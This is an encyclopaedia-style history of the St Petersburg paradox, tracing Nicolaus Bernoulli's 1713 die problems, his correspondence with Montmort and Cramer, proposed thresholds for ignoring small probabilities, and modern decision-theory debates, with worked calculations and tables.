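# Nicolaus Bernoulli's 1713 letter to Montmort and the origin of the St Petersburg paradox

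## The rule of expectation and the five problems of September 1713

The St Petersburg paradox is a puzzle in probability about a game of chance in which the player's expected winnings are infinite, although no sensible person would pay more than a modest sum to play. The game goes back to a letter of 9 September 1713, in which Nicolaus Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician and lawyer, set five problems for his French friend Pierre Rémond de Montmort. In 1728 the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer gave the game its familiar form, with a coin and payoffs that double. The paradox is named after the city whose academy published the best-known answer, a 1738 paper by Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli.

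The game troubled these men because it conflicted with a rule they all relied on, that a game is worth its expectation. The expectation (or expected value) of a game is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

The reasoning behind the rule predates the rule. On 29 July 1654 Blaise Pascal wrote to Pierre de Fermat about how two players should divide the stakes of an unfinished game. In one of his cases, each player has put in 32 pistoles. If the leader wins the next round, he takes all 64; if he loses, the players are level and 32 belong to him. Pascal has the leader argue that 32 pistoles are his whatever happens, and that the players should halve the other 32 because each is equally likely to win them. The leader therefore gets 48 pistoles. The rule gives the same amount, since half of 64 plus half of 32 is 48.

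Christiaan Huygens, the Dutch mathematician and astronomer, turned this kind of reasoning into a general method in a short treatise of 1657. His argument also works on Pascal's numbers. If two people each stake 48 on an even chance and agree that the winner will give the loser 32, the winner keeps 64. The game is fair because neither player has an advantage. Each has paid 48 for an equal chance of 64 or 32, so that chance is worth 48. When the payoffs are not equally likely, one multiplies each payoff by the number of cases that yield it, adds the products and divides by the total number of cases.

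This argument sets the price of a single chance by finding a bargain that neither side could complain about, and it does not depend on playing many times. The early vocabulary is consistent with this. Sheynin (2009), in *Theory of Probability and Statistics As Exemplified in Short Dictums*, notes that Huygens's term was the "value of chance" and that his Latin translator wrote of lots or expectations.

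Montmort thought the principle hardly needed proof. He called Huygens's lemma "nearly an Axiom", a rule of common sense, in the *Avertissement* (notice) to the 1713 edition of his book on games, the *Essay d'analyse sur les jeux de hazard*. In the preface, he extended it from gambling to every decision under uncertainty. One should ask whether the thing hoped for, multiplied by the probability of getting it, equals or exceeds what one has to put in, be it money, credit or trouble. He also applied the rule to the card game pharaon. Someone who stakes a louis of thirteen livres on a card that has already come up three times, with twelve cards left in the pack, might as well give the banker one livre, one sol and eight deniers, which is exactly a twelfth of the stake. He thought the terms of most games were so uneven that one could not win justly, or lose without being a dupe.

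### Nicolaus, Montmort and the book

Nicolaus Bernoulli (1687–1759) grew up with this way of thinking. His uncles Jacob and Johann taught him mathematics at Basel. When Jacob died in 1705, he left unfinished a large work on probability, the *Ars conjectandi* ("The Art of Conjecturing"). It opened with Huygens's treatise and a commentary on it, and its last part was meant to apply the theory to civil, moral and economic life. Nicolaus made his own applications of this kind in a doctoral dissertation in law, which he defended in 1709, aged twenty-one. It covered such matters as when to presume an absent person dead, what to pay for a life annuity and how to run a lottery fairly. In the encyclopaedia entry *Bernoulli, Nicolaus*, Csörgő calls fairness almost an obsession with him and describes expectation, as Nicolaus understood it, as "the mathematical version of justice and equity".

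Nicolaus Bernoulli is easy to confuse with a cousin of the same name (1695–1726), Daniel's elder brother, who travelled with Daniel to St Petersburg in 1725. Carl Boyer wrote in *A History of Mathematics* that the paradox arose in conversations between the two brothers. Salov (2014), in *"The Gibbon of Math History". Who Invented the St. Petersburg Paradox?*, looked for evidence of such conversations and found none. The problem had already been in print for more than a decade when the brothers reached Russia.

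Montmort (1678–1719) was a nobleman who inherited a fortune at twenty-two, served for a while as a canon of Notre-Dame, and gave up the post to marry. He was no gambler, according to David (1962), in *De Montmort*, and it is not quite clear why he chose to write about games of chance. He said that friends had pressed him to calculate the banker's advantage at pharaon, and that he wanted to make up to the public for the loss of Jacob's unfinished book. His *Essay d'analyse* came out in 1708.

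The correspondence began in 1710, when Johann Bernoulli sent Montmort his comments on the book and enclosed some by his nephew. A year later Montmort told Nicolaus that he was planning a new edition and wanted to include their letters. Bellhouse and Fillion (2015), in *Le Her and Other Problems in Probability*, suggest that this offer helped to keep Nicolaus writing, since mathematical printing was expensive and Montmort could afford it. Early in 1713 Nicolaus spent about two months at Montmort's country house helping with the revision. The fifth part of the new edition consists of letters, the last dated 15 November 1713. By late January 1714 Montmort had sent Nicolaus two copies. The September problems were therefore public within months, without a worked solution.

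### The five problems

Nicolaus opened his letter of 9 September with the news that his late uncle's *Ars conjectandi* had just been printed. He wrote that he had no new results on chance to send because he had been kept from research. In return for the problems Montmort had set him, he offered five of his own.

The first problem is a game for two players, A and B, who take turns throwing a four-faced die marked 0, 1, 2 and 3. A puts some écus (silver coins) into a pot and throws first. Each player takes out as many écus as he throws points, but B pays A an écu for a 0, and a player who throws more points than there are écus left adds the excess to the pot. They play until the pot is empty, and the question is how much A must put in at the start to make the game equal. The second problem is the same except that B's écu for a 0 goes into the pot.

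In the third problem, A and B use an ordinary die. A puts one écu in the pot and B throws first. A player who throws an even number takes an écu out. If B throws an odd number, he adds an écu to the pot, but if A does, he adds nothing. The problem is to find each player's lot. Montmort took a long time to satisfy himself that neither player has the advantage. It is quicker to see this from B's side. He is equally likely to win or lose an écu on each of his throws, so his expectation is zero, and since the pot ends empty, A's must be zero as well.

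The fourth and fifth problems need no pot and no turns. In the fourth, A promises B one écu if B throws a six with an ordinary die on the first throw, two écus if the six first comes on the second throw, three if on the third, four if on the fourth, and so on without limit. What is B's expectation? The fifth problem repeats the question with other payoffs in place of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. In the version translated by the mathematician Richard Pulskamp in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), Nicolaus lists four alternatives:

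- 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on (powers of 2);
- 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on (powers of 3);
- 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on (squares);
- 1, 8, 27, 64 and so on (cubes).

Pulskamp's earlier translation of the printed letters, *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli with Montmort* (2009), gives only two sequences, the cubes and the strange "1, 2, 4, 9, 16, 25". Both have finite expectations (about 55 écus for the second, taken literally), so without the powers of 2 and 3 the fifth problem would have no infinite expectation.

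The shorter list looks like a copying slip. A copyist whose eye jumped from the 4 in "1, 2, 4, 8" to the 4 in "1, 4, 9" would turn the longer list into exactly the shorter one. The later letters also favour the longer list. Nicolaus treated 1, 2, 4, 8 as part of the fifth problem when he wrote to Montmort in February 1714, and Cramer, who cited the problem by its printed page, took doubling payoffs from it. Some doubt about the wording remains because, although Montmort professed to print the letters as written, Bellhouse and Fillion quote Nicolaus thanking him for correcting, editing and clarifying his.

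Nicolaus's game in this letter used a die, not a coin as people often say. He wrote of "an ordinary die" and a six, and Cramer simplified the game to a coin in 1728. Daniel Bernoulli is partly to blame for the mistake, since in his 1738 paper, which Salov quotes, he described the coin game as the last of the five problems his cousin had sent to Montmort.

The other mistake is to assume that the letter already states the paradox. Nicolaus asked only for an expectation. He did not write that it was infinite, ask what anyone would pay, or say that a sensible person would disagree with the calculation. He added only that most of the problems were not difficult but that Montmort would find "something most curious", without saying in which of them. Csörgő writes that Nicolaus invented the problem accidentally, and he may well have come upon it by chance while varying the fourth problem, but the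 remark reads as if he had already done the calculation.

### Working out the die game

The first six comes on throw k if the k − 1 throws before it all miss, each with probability 5/6, and throw k then succeeds, with probability 1/6. The chance of this is

(1/6)(5/6)ᵏ⁻¹,

that is, 1/6 for the first throw, 5/36 for the second, 25/216 for the third. To find B's expectation one multiplies each chance by its payoff and adds.

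For the fourth problem, call the following sum S:

S = 1 + 2(5/6) + 3(5/6)² + 4(5/6)³ + …

The expectation is S/6. Multiplying S by 5/6 moves every term one place to the right, and subtracting the result from S leaves

S − (5/6)S = 1 + 5/6 + (5/6)² + (5/6)³ + …

The left side is S/6, which is the expectation. The right side is a geometric series that sums to 1/(1 − 5/6) = 6. So B's chance is worth 6 écus, and S is 36.

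The same subtraction, which replaces each payoff with its increase over the one before, also works for the squares and the cubes. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 go up by 1, 3, 5, 7, or 2k − 1 at throw k. The sum of the terms k(5/6)ᵏ⁻¹ is 36 and the sum of the terms (5/6)ᵏ⁻¹ is 6, so the expectation is 2 × 36 − 6 = 66 écus. The cubes go up by 1, 7, 19, 37, or 3k² − 3k + 1. Their expectation also requires the sum of the terms k²(5/6)ᵏ⁻¹, which is six times the expectation for the squares, or 396. The result is 3 × 396 − 3 × 36 + 6 = 1,086 écus.

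With powers of 2, the payoff at throw k is 2ᵏ⁻¹, and the product of chance and payoff is (1/6)(5/3)ᵏ⁻¹, so each term is 5/3 times the one before it. With powers of 3, each term is 5/2 times the one before it. Because the terms keep growing, the sum is infinite in both cases. The table gives the amount, in écus, that each of a few throws contributes to the expectation.

| Payoffs | Throw 1 | Throw 10 | Throw 20 | Throw 40 | Expectation |
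|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 … | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 6 |
| Squares | 0.17 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 0.22 | 66 |
| Cubes | 0.17 | 32 | 42 | 8.7 | 1,086 |
| Powers of 2 | 0.17 | 17 | 2,735 | 75 million | infinite |
| Powers of 3 | 0.17 | 636 | 6.1 million | 551 trillion | infinite |

At the tenth throw the cubes are still larger than the powers of 2, and their contributions to the expectation keep rising until the sixteenth. They then fall because the cubes grow by a smaller and smaller proportion, while the chance of getting that far falls by a sixth at every throw. Between throws 40 and 41, for example, the payoff rises by less than 8 per cent. The sum becomes infinite once the payoff grows by 20 per cent a throw, which exactly offsets the falling chance and makes every term 1/6. The payoff in Nicolaus's doubling die game grows by 100 per cent a throw, well above that threshold. In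 Cramer's coin game the chance halves at each throw, so doubling the payoff exactly offsets it and every term is 1/2.

None of this shows in the wording of the fifth problem. Nicolaus joined the four progressions with "or", as if they were variations on one exercise, and put the two that give an infinite expectation first. Anyone who tried only the squares and the cubes would get a large but finite expectation each time, and those were the two that Montmort named in his reply that November.

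## Nicolaus and Montmort on the infinite answer, 1713–1716

Montmort answered on 15 November 1713, in the last letter he included in his book. He wrote that the last two problems had "no difficulty". He said they only required summing series whose numerators are squares, cubes and so on and whose denominators form a geometric progression, and that Nicolaus's late uncle Jacob had shown how to do this.

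This is true of the squares and the cubes, but Montmort had evidently not tried the powers of 2 or 3, whose series have no finite sum. He was busy with the book, which was at the printer's, and with the card game Le Her, which took up much of his letter. He, Nicolaus and two of Montmort's friends had been arguing about the game for two years.

### An expectation of minus a quarter

On 20 February 1714 Nicolaus agreed that the two problems were easy, but told Montmort that he should still have solved them, because he would have noticed something very curious. Nicolaus then solved them himself in a few lines, without summing a series.

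Let x be B's expectation before the first throw, and y his expectation once the first throw has missed. One face of the die wins him an écu and the other five leave him with y, so by Huygens's rule

x = (1 + 5y)/6.

In the fourth problem, a player who has missed once could win 2, 3, 4, 5 écus and so on, instead of 1, 2, 3, 4. Every prize is one écu larger, so y = x + 1. Then 6x = 5x + 6, and x = 6, which agrees with the series.

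When the prizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the sequence remaining after a miss is twice the original, so y = 2x. The equation is then 6x = 1 + 10x, which gives x = −1/4. B can only receive money in this game, yet it seems that A should pay him a quarter of an écu to play. With powers of 3, the same steps give x = −1/9.

The mistake is subtracting 10x from both sides of 6x = 1 + 10x. If x is infinite, the equation holds because both sides are infinite, but the subtraction is invalid because infinity minus infinity has no definite value. The algebra therefore proves only that if B's expectation is finite, it equals −1/4. Since positive amounts cannot add up to a negative one, the expectation is not finite.

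The −1/4 does have a meaning, however. If one counts only the first n throws, B's expectation in the doubling game is

(5/3)ⁿ/4 − 1/4.

The first term grows without limit, and dropping it leaves Nicolaus's answer. In the fourth problem, the expectation from the first n throws is 6 − (n + 6)(5/6)ⁿ. The term that depends on n approaches zero as n grows, so dropping it gives the correct expectation, 6.

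### "More than infinity"

Nicolaus called the value −1/4 a contradiction. Meusnier (2006), in *Nicolas, neveu exemplaire*, counts two contradictions: a game without losses has a negative value, and the two methods disagree, since the series gives infinity. He adds that commentators on the paradox start from the infinite sum and ignore this earlier step.

Nicolaus suggested that the two answers agree. A fraction gets larger as its denominator gets smaller. If −1/4 is written as 1/−4, its denominator is less than zero, so one might say that it is greater than 1/0 and B's expectation is "more than infinity".

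Barbeau and Leah (1976), in *Euler's 1760 Paper on Divergent Series*, trace this idea back at least to the English mathematician John Wallis. In his *Arithmetica infinitorum* of 1655, Wallis used the rule that the area under the curve y = xᵖ between 0 and 1 is 1/(p + 1). For 1/x the rule gives 1/0, or infinity, and for 1/x² it gives 1/−1. But the curve 1/x² lies above 1/x between 0 and 1, so it must have the larger area. Wallis concluded that 1/−1 is greater than infinity.

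The die game behaves the same way. If each prize is r times the one before, the recursion gives x = 1/(6 − 5r). For r = 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.4, the formula gives 1/2, 1/1, 1/0 and 1/−1, and for r = 2 it gives 1/−4. In the paper that Barbeau and Leah translate, Leonhard Euler cites this same sequence of fractions as the argument of people who believed in quantities greater than infinity. He found the argument ingenious but unsatisfactory. If the −1 below zero and the −1 above infinity are different numbers, the ordinary rules of calculation break down, and if they are the same number, the difficulty remains.

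Euler preferred to redefine the sum of a series as the finite expression from which the series arises. By that definition, the sum of the series for the doubling game is −1/4, but this sum is not a total of B's possible winnings, and there is no reason to treat it as a price.

It is hard to tell how seriously Nicolaus took the idea. He introduced it with "one might say" and half apologised for the expression. According to another encyclopaedia entry, *Bernoulli, Nikolaus I*, he was discussing the convergence of series with Leibniz in these years, and in the 1740s he criticised Euler for using divergent series indiscriminately.

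### Counting small chances as nothing

Nicolaus did not think B should pay this amount, whether it was infinity or more than infinity. He wrote that B would always lose, because it is morally impossible for him not to throw a six in a finite number of throws. The chance of missing a hundred times in a row is about one in 83 million. The prize is finite whenever the six comes.

He concluded that the just value of an expectation is not always the average the rule prescribes, although he knew this went "against our fundamental rule". He explained that cases with a very small probability must be counted as nothing, even when they contribute a very great expectation. This was the first proposed solution to the paradox.

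The explanation goes further than the argument before it. The argument about certain loss shows that an infinite price is too high without ignoring any outcome of positive probability, since an endless run of misses has probability zero and every other outcome gives B a finite prize. It does not justify ignoring a first six on the fortieth throw, which is unlikely but possible. But unless B ignores such cases, the game is worth more than any finite price under the rule.

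Nicolaus gave no figure in 1714 for how small a probability had to be before it could be ignored. The table shows B's expectation, in écus, if he counts only the first 10, 20 or 40 throws.

| Throws counted | Chance that the game lasts longer | Fourth problem | Doubling game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 3.4 | 41 |
| 20 | 2.6% | 5.3 | 6,838 |
| 40 | 0.07% | 5.97 | 187 million |
| All | – | 6 | infinite |

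Nicolaus saw that his proposal also affected the fourth problem, and wondered whether 6 écus was too much. The table suggests that the correction to that figure would be small unless B ignored quite large chances. In the doubling game, the value depends almost entirely on how small a chance must be before B ignores it.

He also applied the idea to lotteries with one or two great prizes and a very large number of tickets. He thought a single ticket was worth less than the prize money divided by the number of tickets. Suppose there are 100,000 tickets, one prize of 50,000 écus and 50,000 prizes of one écu. By that division, a ticket is worth one écu. A buyer who counts his chance of the great prize as nothing will value the ticket at half an écu.

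The organiser, however, cannot count the great prize as nothing, because somebody is certain to win it. If he sold every ticket for half an écu, he would take in 50,000 écus and pay out 100,000. Huygens's argument had produced a price that was fair to both sides, and Nicolaus's proposal loses this property. Nicolaus did not discuss this in the letter, although his dissertation had dealt partly with lotteries.

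In that dissertation, Nicolaus had already treated a small number as if it were zero, with a bad result. He imagined an accused man with ten pieces of evidence against him, each of which made him twice as likely to be innocent as guilty. Nicolaus multiplied ten factors of 2/3, got 1,024/59,049, and declared this so small that the man was almost certainly guilty. As Meusnier points out, the same method gives 1/59,049 for the man's guilt, which is far smaller.

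### Montmort's sixteen pages

Montmort replied on 24 March 1714. He accepted the 6 and thought the 1/−4 "well found", but he could not believe that the player's advantage in the doubling game was infinite, let alone more than infinite. He was also unwilling to abandon "our lemma, which must be generally true", the principle he had just described in print as nearly an axiom.

The lemma makes the advantage infinite, so to keep the lemma Montmort had to accept the infinite price or find some reason why the lemma did not apply to the amounts of money in this game. He did neither. He agreed that the matter deserved study and told Nicolaus that nobody was more capable of it.

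With the dice, Nicolaus gave the player's likely losses more weight than the calculation, but he and Montmort had taken the reverse positions on a similar question in their argument over Le Her. Each player in that game decides whether to change a card, and the best choice depends on what the other player does. As Bellhouse and Fillion describe the dispute, Nicolaus considered the game solved once one knew the strategy with the best guaranteed result. Montmort wanted to know what to advise an actual player, who might do better against a weak opponent, and thought no calculation could settle it.

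A year later, on 22 March 1715, Montmort returned to the two problems on the thirty-first page of a letter. He wrote that he had jotted down enough on them to fill at least sixteen pages, but did not have the strength to begin such a task. Nicolaus reminded him on 31 March 1716. On 28 December, Montmort asked for more time "because I am absent-minded and lazy" (Pulskamp's translation). By then his interests had moved from probability to infinite series, on which he published a paper in 1717. He died in 1719, and the published letters on the problem contain nothing more from him.

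These later letters seem to have stayed unpublished until 1975, when extracts appeared in Otto Spiess's chapter on the prehistory of the Petersburg problem, in the third volume of Jacob Bernoulli's collected works. Pulskamp, who translated from that chapter, cites Montmort's book as a printed source for the two letters of 1713, but only Spiess's chapter for those of 1714–1716. Bellhouse and Fillion describe the correspondence after 1713 as unpublished and largely ignored by historians.

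For more than two and a half centuries, readers of the *Essay d'analyse* could find the problem on page 402 and, five pages later, Montmort's assurance that it was easy. Later writers who wanted to ignore small probabilities could not have found Nicolaus's version of the idea there. Cramer's letter of 1728 gives no sign that he knew Nicolaus had proposed a solution fourteen years earlier. Meusnier credits the 1975 volume with finally giving Nicolaus a place of his own in the history of probability.

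### Infinite expectations today

Mathematicians now call the doubling game's series divergent, which here means that its running total eventually passes any given number. Some say that such a game has an infinite expectation, and others say that it has none. The historian Gérard Jorland, whom Meusnier quotes, takes the second view. He credits the mathematician William Feller with showing that a game without an expectation can still have a fair stake if the stake varies. In Feller's scheme, the price of each game rises with the number of games to be played. This works for Cramer's coin game but not for Nicolaus's doubling die game, where a single prize tends to make up a large part of the total winnings however many games one plays.

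Another drawback of calling the expectation infinite is that it makes all such games equal. A game has the same value even if its prizes are doubled or the player has only a half chance of being allowed to play. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, proposes to distinguish these cases with hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include many different infinite ones. Each infinite number corresponds to a sequence. For example, 1, 2, 3 and so on gives ω, and 2, 4, 6 and so on gives 2ω.

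Ord values a game by going through its possible payoffs in increasing order and keeping a running total of what each adds to the expectation. In a coin game that pays 2, 4, 8 and so on, each payoff adds 1, so the total up to any amount is the number of powers of 2, starting from 2, up to that amount. The game is therefore worth log₂ω, rounded down, and a 50% chance of playing it is worth half as much. For the die, the method gives the doubling game a value of order ω^0.74 and the tripling game a value of order ω^0.83, so the tripling game is worth infinitely more.

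This would not have answered Nicolaus's objection, which Ord raises against his own theory. A player who gives up something of infinite value for the game knows he will end up with a finite prize and regret the trade. Ord replies that any finite price is too low, because a version of the game that stops after enough tosses already has a higher expectation. His best guess is that, when infinities are involved, a gamble can be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes.

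But Ord's case against finite prices relies on applying the ordinary rule to the shortened game, and Nicolaus doubted the rule there too. If his doubling game stops after forty throws, its expectation is 187 million écus, but a player who paid that much would have about a 1 in 186 chance of getting his money back.

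## Cramer's coin game and the dispute over small probabilities, 1728

On 21 May 1728 Gabriel Cramer wrote to Nicolaus from London that he believed he had solved the fifth problem, which he had read in Montmort's book. To simplify the case, he replaced the die with a coin. The player tosses it until heads appears and receives 1 coin if heads comes on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, 8 on the fourth and so on.

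Every toss adds half a coin to the expectation:

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

Cramer called the result a paradox because the calculation makes the fair price of playing infinite, yet "there is no person of good sense" who would give even 20 coins. He explained the difference between the calculation and the common estimate by saying that mathematicians value money by its quantity, while sensible people value it by the use they can make of it.

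### A cap and a square root

The expectation is infinite because of the enormous sums the player would receive if heads came very late, say on the hundredth toss. Cramer wrote that such a sum would give him no more pleasure than 10 or 20 million coins, and no more reason to play. He therefore treated every payoff above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) coins as if it were 2²⁴. The first 24 tosses still add ½ each, or 12 in all. From the 25th toss on, the payoff stays the same while its chance keeps halving, so the remaining tosses add ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. The game is worth 12 + 1 = 13 coins.

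The game's value depends little on where one puts the cap. A cap of 2ⁿ coins makes the game worth n/2 + 1 coins, so doubling the cap adds only half a coin. Someone with no use for more than about a thousand coins (2¹⁰) would value the game at 6, and someone with no use for more than about a trillion (2⁴⁰) would value it at 21.

Cramer admitted that the cap was not exactly right, since 100 million coins please a person more than 10 million, though not ten times as much. In a postscript he tried a smoother assumption, that the moral value of a sum is its square root. Forty million then gives twice the pleasure of ten million. The moral expectation of the game is

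½√1 + ¼√2 + ⅛√4 + …

Each term is 1/√2, or about 0.71, times the one before it, so the sum is ½ ÷ (1 − 1/√2) = 1.71.

This is an amount of pleasure, not a price. Cramer argued that the equivalent is the sum whose loss would cause as much sorrow as the moral expectation gives pleasure. If losing e coins causes the player √e of sorrow, then √e = 1.71, and squaring converts this back into coins, e = 1.71² = 2.91. The entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly gives this price, rounded to 2.9, as the expected utility.

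Cramer thought that a price just under 3 coins was closer to the common estimate than 13 coins. He did not believe the square root assumption, and doubted that anyone could find a really reasonable one of this kind. He was satisfied that such a calculation could show why a sensible man should not pay an infinite sum.

### The same calculations with a die

Cramer offered all this as a solution to Nicolaus's problem, but it does not work for the die game Nicolaus had set. With the same cap, the first 24 throws of the doubling die game contribute about 52,800 coins to the expected value. The player has a 1.3% chance of getting past them and receiving the full 2²⁴ coins, which adds another 211,000, for a total of about 263,800.

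The square root does worse, because with a die each term of the moral expectation is (5/6)√2, or 1.18, times the one before it, so the sum is infinite again. In the coin game, raising the payoff to any power below 1 gives a finite sum, but in the die game the power has to be below about 0.26. The fourth root is just low enough, and it gives an equivalent of about 118,000 coins. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger made the general point that large enough payoffs can make the sum infinite for any moral value without an upper limit.

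Replacing the die with a coin also changes what a sensible person would pay. A player who gives 20 coins comes out ahead only if he wins at least 32, which takes five misses in a row. The chance is 1/32 with a coin but (5/6)⁵, or about 40%, with a die. Cramer's remark that nobody of good sense would give 20 coins is therefore convincing for his own game but doubtful for Nicolaus's, since many sensible people might accept a 40% chance of winning 32 coins or more.

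The coin simplified the arithmetic and made the large payoffs rare enough for a low price to seem obvious. It also put the game exactly on the boundary between a finite and an infinite expectation, where a mild correction is enough to bring the price down.

### "Morally certain" to lose

Nicolaus Bernoulli replied on 3 July that Cramer had solved only part of the problem. Cramer had shown that the equivalent need not be infinite, but in Bernoulli's view he had missed the true reason the calculation differs from the common estimate. Bernoulli argued that a man refuses to give 20 coins because he has a very small chance of winning anything and believes the loss "morally certain", not because he thinks 100 million would please him little more than 10 million.

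Cramer's figure of 13 is open to this objection. Only 2½ of those coins come from the first five tosses, and the other 10½ come from later tosses, each with at most a 1/64 chance of ending the game. A player who paid 13 coins would lose money fifteen times out of sixteen. The square-root price is less open to the objection, since a player who pays 2.9 coins has a one in four chance of getting at least 4.

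On Nicolaus's view, finding the just equivalent requires knowing how small a probability must be before it counts as nothing. He admitted that this was impossible to determine. The limits have "a certain latitude", and there is no more reason to treat a chance of 1/100 as nothing than a chance of 1/99. His uncle Jacob had wanted magistrates to fix such limits for judges, suggesting in the *Ars conjectandi* that they might decide whether 99/100 of certainty was enough or whether 999/1000 was needed (Neugebauer 2010, *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*).

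Having no such ruling, Nicolaus took his threshold from Cramer's 20 coins. A sensible man who refuses to give 20 because he is sure of receiving less must think it morally impossible to win 32 coins or more. The chance of this is 1/64 + 1/128 + 1/256 + … = 1/32, so he treats any probability of 1/32 or less as zero. The payoff of 16 coins has a probability of exactly 1/32, so he ignores that too. Only the first four tosses remain, and the game is worth 4 × ½ = 2 coins.

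Nicolaus was not sure of this, and added a second argument. The man thinks every payoff below 20 possible, so he should keep the 16 and ignore only probabilities smaller than 1/32. This makes the game worth 2½ coins, the figure Nicolaus gave when he repeated the argument to Daniel in 1732. (The English translation of the 1728 letter has 2 for both arguments, probably by a slip.)

The half coin is missing because Nicolaus got his 1/32 by adding up the chances of many payoffs, and then applied it to one payoff at a time. The payoffs of 16, 32, 64 and so on each have a chance of 1/32 or less, so the man can ignore every one of them, but their combined chance is 1/16, which he cannot ignore. In the die game the difference is much larger. Each payoff from the eleventh throw on has a chance below 1/32, and ignoring them all leaves a value of 41 écus. If the player ignores only the highest payoffs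 whose combined chance is below 1/32, he has to count twenty throws, and the value is 6,838 écus.

There is also something circular about the argument. It starts from a refusal to give 20 coins, so it cannot explain that refusal.

Cramer answered from Leiden on 27 September. He said he had only looked for a reason that would persuade himself not to pay an infinite sum to play, and had not claimed to guess why other people refuse. He thought this reason would carry weight even with someone who took very small chances into account, which most people do not. He also saw a practical advantage in his method, because he could ask himself how much wealth would content him but could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

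This was a partial retreat, since his first letter had asked about the common estimate and described how "men of good sense" value money. But it separated why people refuse from whether they have a good reason to, two questions that Nicolaus had treated as one. The practical advantage is slight in the coin game, where halving the threshold changes the price by half a coin, the same as doubling the cap does.

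### Choosing a threshold

Later writers proposed a figure anyway. The French naturalist Buffon, who learned of the game from Cramer, argued in 1777 that one may disregard a probability of 1/10,000, because a healthy man of fifty-six disregards his chance of dying within the day, which is about that large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such men's behavior does not prove that disregarding the risk is rational. According to Neugebauer, Daniel Bernoulli approved of the idea in a letter to Buffon but wanted a limit of 1/100,000.

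In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) reports two more proposals. The French mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, also on the basis of mortality figures. The philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks the threshold can reasonably differ from person to person. The table shows what the two games are worth if a player ignores the highest payoffs whose combined chance does not exceed each threshold.

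| Threshold | Proposed by | Coin game | Doubling die game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | Nicolaus | 2½ | 6,838 |
| 1/10,000 | Buffon | 7 | 52 billion |
| 1/144,768 | Condorcet | 9 | 110 trillion |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton | 25½ | 3 × 10⁴² |

Under Monton's threshold, the coin game is worth more than the 20 coins that Cramer thought no sensible person would give. None of the thresholds gives a believable price for the die game. To bring its value down to about 25 écus, a player would have to ignore a 19% chance that the game goes beyond nine throws.

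### Do people ignore small chances?

Neugebauer ran an experiment to test Nicolaus's claim about why people refuse, using versions of the coin game that stop at a maximum payoff. If people ignore small chances, raising the maximum beyond a certain point should not make them pay more.

In Hannover he auctioned the game to 137 economics students, who bid their own money. The maximum payout was €250, €1,000, €10,000 or unlimited, and the median bid for each version was between €1.50 and €2.01. Interviewers then asked 361 people in a university restaurant what they would pay. The median answer rose from €1 to €2 to €3 as the maximum rose from €10 to €16 to €32, and stayed at €3 for maximums of €50, €100 and €1,000. These answers only loosely matched what people did. Of the 99 people who named a price of €5 or more, 19 bought the game when the interviewer offered it for €5.

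A third experiment tested the threshold with real money in an auction among 232 students in Granada. The table shows the average bids alongside each game's expectation and the price that follows from Cramer's square root.

| Maximum payoff | Expectation | Square-root price | Average bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| €16 | €3.00 | €2.34 | €1.44 |
| €32 | €3.50 | €2.50 | €2.06 |
| €64 | €4.00 | €2.62 | €2.09 |
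| €128 | €4.50 | €2.70 | €2.16 |
| €1,024 | €6.00 | €2.84 | €2.12 |

Bids were lower for the €16 game than for most of the longer games, but did not differ significantly among the longer games. Neugebauer concluded that people behave as if chances below 1/32 were zero, as Nicolaus had supposed.

The bids are evidence against the plain expectation, which rises by €2.50 between the €32 and €1,024 games, but they are much weaker evidence about who was right in 1728. The square-root price rises by only 34 cents over the same range, which is about one standard error for groups of 44 and 62 students whose bids varied widely. The €16 game is also a problem for Nicolaus. None of its payoffs has a chance below 1/16, so his threshold removes nothing, yet the average bid was less than half the expectation. Something besides small chances kept the bids down. In the restaurant survey, people with higher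 incomes named higher prices, which suggests that the value of money to the player matters too.

### Nicolausian discounting

Philosophers have taken up the other question, whether one should ignore small chances. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton argues that one should, and he named the policy Nicolausian discounting. He argues that people who always maximize expected utility will, in some situations, almost certainly end up poor and "on death's door" for no good reason, which resembles Nicolaus's remark of 1714 that the player would always lose. One of his cases is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of his honesty seems to justify handing over the wallet. The preprint *Bounding the Long Tail* proposes a similar cut-off for AI agents, to stop people exploiting them with such offers.

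Nicholas Smith had defended a weaker view in 2014. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that no decision rule can require infinite precision, so the rule that one should ignore outcomes of probability zero must allow some tolerance around zero. On this view, people may ignore very small chances but need not, so someone who takes them into account could still pay a fortune for the coin game without being irrational.

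Much of the criticism concerns the difficulty behind Nicolaus's missing half coin. Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, gives a finite example. Someone who ignores outcomes with a probability below 1 in 15,000 wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One house in 10,000 of this type has asbestos in its walls, and the asbestos is equally likely to be blue or brown, which are equally harmful. If blue and brown asbestos are listed as separate outcomes, each has a chance of 1 in 20,000, so the person ignores both and drills. If they are listed together as "asbestos", the chance is 1 in 10,000, which is too high to ignore, and the person should not drill if the harm is bad enough. The wall and the evidence are the same in both cases. Ordinary expected utility theory gives the same answer however the outcomes are listed.

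Insisting on the most detailed list does not help, because with enough detail about the dust, every possible result of drilling falls below the threshold, leaving nothing to base a decision on.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, suggest a repair called tail discounting, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two extreme ends, except to break ties. Because it ranks outcomes by value, blue and brown asbestos get the same rank. Nicolaus's second argument treats the upper end in much this way, keeping the 16 coins and dropping everything above 20.

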